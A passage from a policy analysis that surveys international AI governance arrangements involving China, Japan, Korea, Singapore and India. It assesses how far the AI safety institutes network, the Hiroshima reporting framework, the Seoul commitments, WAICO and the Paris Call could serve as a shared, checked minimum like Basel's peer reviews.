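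Asian governments have joined many international arrangements on AI. The table lists the ones most likely to work as a minimum.

| Arrangement | Which of the five take part | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Japan, Korea, Singapore | Joint research and common testing methods | Nobody |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Companies and other organisations in Japan, Korea and India | A yearly public report on managing AI risks | Nobody |
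| ASEAN guide | Singapore | Voluntary good practice by companies | Nobody |
| APEC AI Initiative | China, Japan, Korea, Singapore | Cooperation on skills, infrastructure and policy | Nobody |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement | Korea, Singapore | Efforts to promote ethical AI frameworks | A joint committee, without grades |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | All five, through their standards bodies | A system for managing AI in companies that choose it | Private auditors |
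| Seoul frontier commitments | Companies in Korea and China | Published limits on acceptable risk | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Training, technology sharing and cooperation | Nobody |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | All five | General principles | Nobody |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Japan, though reports conflict | Testing, disclosure and incident sharing | Nobody |
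| Council of Europe AI treaty | Japan, as a signatory | Protection of rights, democracy and the rule of law | Other parties, through reports |

Nothing in the table compares each member's national rules with an agreed minimum and publishes a grade, as Basel's peer reviews do.

### Testing methods and company reports

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has the most relevant expertise, but its *Mission Statement* (2024) commits no member to require a test. The statement sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and inclusion, and qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Neither China nor India belongs to the network, so China, which has the most binding AI rules in the region, has no part in writing the network's methods.

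American priorities have affected the network too. The United States founded it in November 2024, then renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected evolving priorities. The network's work has continued, and includes the practices for automated testing described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

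In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability, and making results comparable. Singapore's institute wrote a companion piece on testing whole AI systems, not only the models inside them. Singapore's accredited testers do similar work.

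Japan, Korea and Singapore could turn this guidance into a minimum without a treaty if each required developers to commission tests that follow it. Singapore could start by making adherence to the guidance a condition of accreditation. But a common testing method alone could encourage competition toward either lighter or stricter rules, because companies that want lighter rules and customers who want stricter ones could both compare countries more easily. Governments would stop competing over how much to require only if they agreed on a pass mark.

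The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the Hiroshima Process reporting framework, in which organisations answer questions about how they manage AI risks. By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports.

| Country | Reports |
|---|---|
| Japan | 17 |
| United States | 14 |
| France | 10 |
| Korea | 3 |
| India | 2 |
| China and Singapore | 0 |
| Other countries | 14 |

Japanese companies evidently respond to a voluntary scheme that their own government launched, which supports the idea that guidance carries more weight in Japan than elsewhere. Two of Korea's three reports came from Fayston Preparatory School, so its total is less impressive than it looks. Infosys, an IT services company, wrote both of India's reports.

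The OECD does not review or verify the reports organisations submit, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the Hiroshima code of conduct. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* asks for a report at least every 12 months. Seven Japanese companies published their first in April 2025. Five published a second in October 2026, about 18 months later, and SoftBank and Preferred Networks had not done so by late November. The OECD may have caused some of the delay by launching a new version of the framework in May 2026. The new version is meant to bring in more small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026), which should widen participation but does little to constrain the few developers of the most capable models.

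The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit made more demanding promises. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Samsung and Naver of Korea and Zhipu AI of China, now called Z.AI, were among the 16 original signatories. However, each company sets its own limit, so a developer that wants more freedom can choose a higher one.

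### Regional agreements and technical standards

Singapore is the only one of the five that belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and added recommendations on generative AI in 2025. In Nachiappan's volume, Jose Miguelito Enriquez gives three reasons for keeping ASEAN's guidance voluntary: the technology changes quickly, members differ greatly in wealth and expertise, and binding rules would achieve little where officials can't enforce them. Six members account for nearly 98% of the region's digital economy. Enriquez admits that national ambitions can easily override regional goals when nobody enforces the rules, and suggests that ASEAN's working group on AI could monitor what members do.

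APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes all of the five except India, adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 at its 2025 summit in Korea. The initiative promotes the use of AI and cooperation on skills and infrastructure, but sets no safety duties. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement is a trade agreement that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and Korea joined in 2024. China applied to join in 2021. The agreement is binding, but under its AI article members only have to try to promote ethical frameworks, a standard almost any government could meet.

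Technical standards involve all five countries and are subject to outside checks. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how a company should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and review its systems, and private auditors can certify companies that do so. But auditors examine a company's procedures, not how dangerous its model is, and certification is voluntary.

A regulator could make such a standard compulsory, and trade law gives governments some reason to use international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers, members should base technical rules for products on international standards where these exist, and justify rules that restrict trade more than necessary. It is uncertain how far the agreement covers AI services. Where it applies, it could put the strictest countries at a disadvantage, because a government that goes beyond the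 standard has to defend its rule and a government with no rule does not. Under Basel, a country can always require more capital without justifying this to its trading partners.

### Shanghai and Paris

In July 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai and eight joined soon after. Of the five, only China is a member. But seven of ASEAN's eleven members belong, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, so the organisation could matter to countries that compete with Singapore for investment.

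The organisation's priorities are training people in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the United Nations. The founding agreement refers to safe and trustworthy AI, but the account of it by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, includes no testing requirement and no review of members' rules. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. If they did, the result might be a kind of shared minimum, though it would probably cover labelling and content more than dangerous capabilities. Caixin Global (2026) describes the organisation as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards, which is a competition for influence over rules that can continue even if no developer moves.

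France's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 9 November 2026) goes into much more detail on frontier models. In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing these models and managing their risks. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting a model down. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

Sources disagree about whether Japan signed the Paris Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Japan, and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six governments, without Japan, and ten companies. The extra company is Tokyo-based Sakana AI. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Prime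 Minister Takaichi did not sign. It is somewhat more likely that Japan signed, because the Dutch list is an official document and the other two sources are news reports. None of the lists includes China, Korea, Singapore or India.

Japan's signature would change little in any case. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires almost nothing in a country whose authorities have set no binding standards for developers. The text sets no common limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the document weak. The signatories also commit to sharing information about serious incidents and to early warning systems, but they leave open whether this needs a new mechanism for cooperation. The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

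The Paris summit of February 2025 shows that it is easier to get countries to sign a statement that asks less. The Prime Minister of Canada's list of signatories to the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI includes all five Asian countries, and the statement asks nothing specific of developers. Smaller groups are trying to be more precise. In October 2026 the G7's digital ministers, including Japan's, discussed the safety of frontier models, and their chair's statement included the option of setting up a high-level expert group, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

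The closest thing to Basel's reviews is the reporting duty in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which most of the region has not signed. Countries that ratify the convention must report to the other parties within two years, and periodically after that, on what they have done to carry it out. Japan signed in February 2025, but signing alone does not create this duty. The convention also lets each country choose how to deal with risks from private companies, so Japan could probably satisfy it with its existing laws and guidance.
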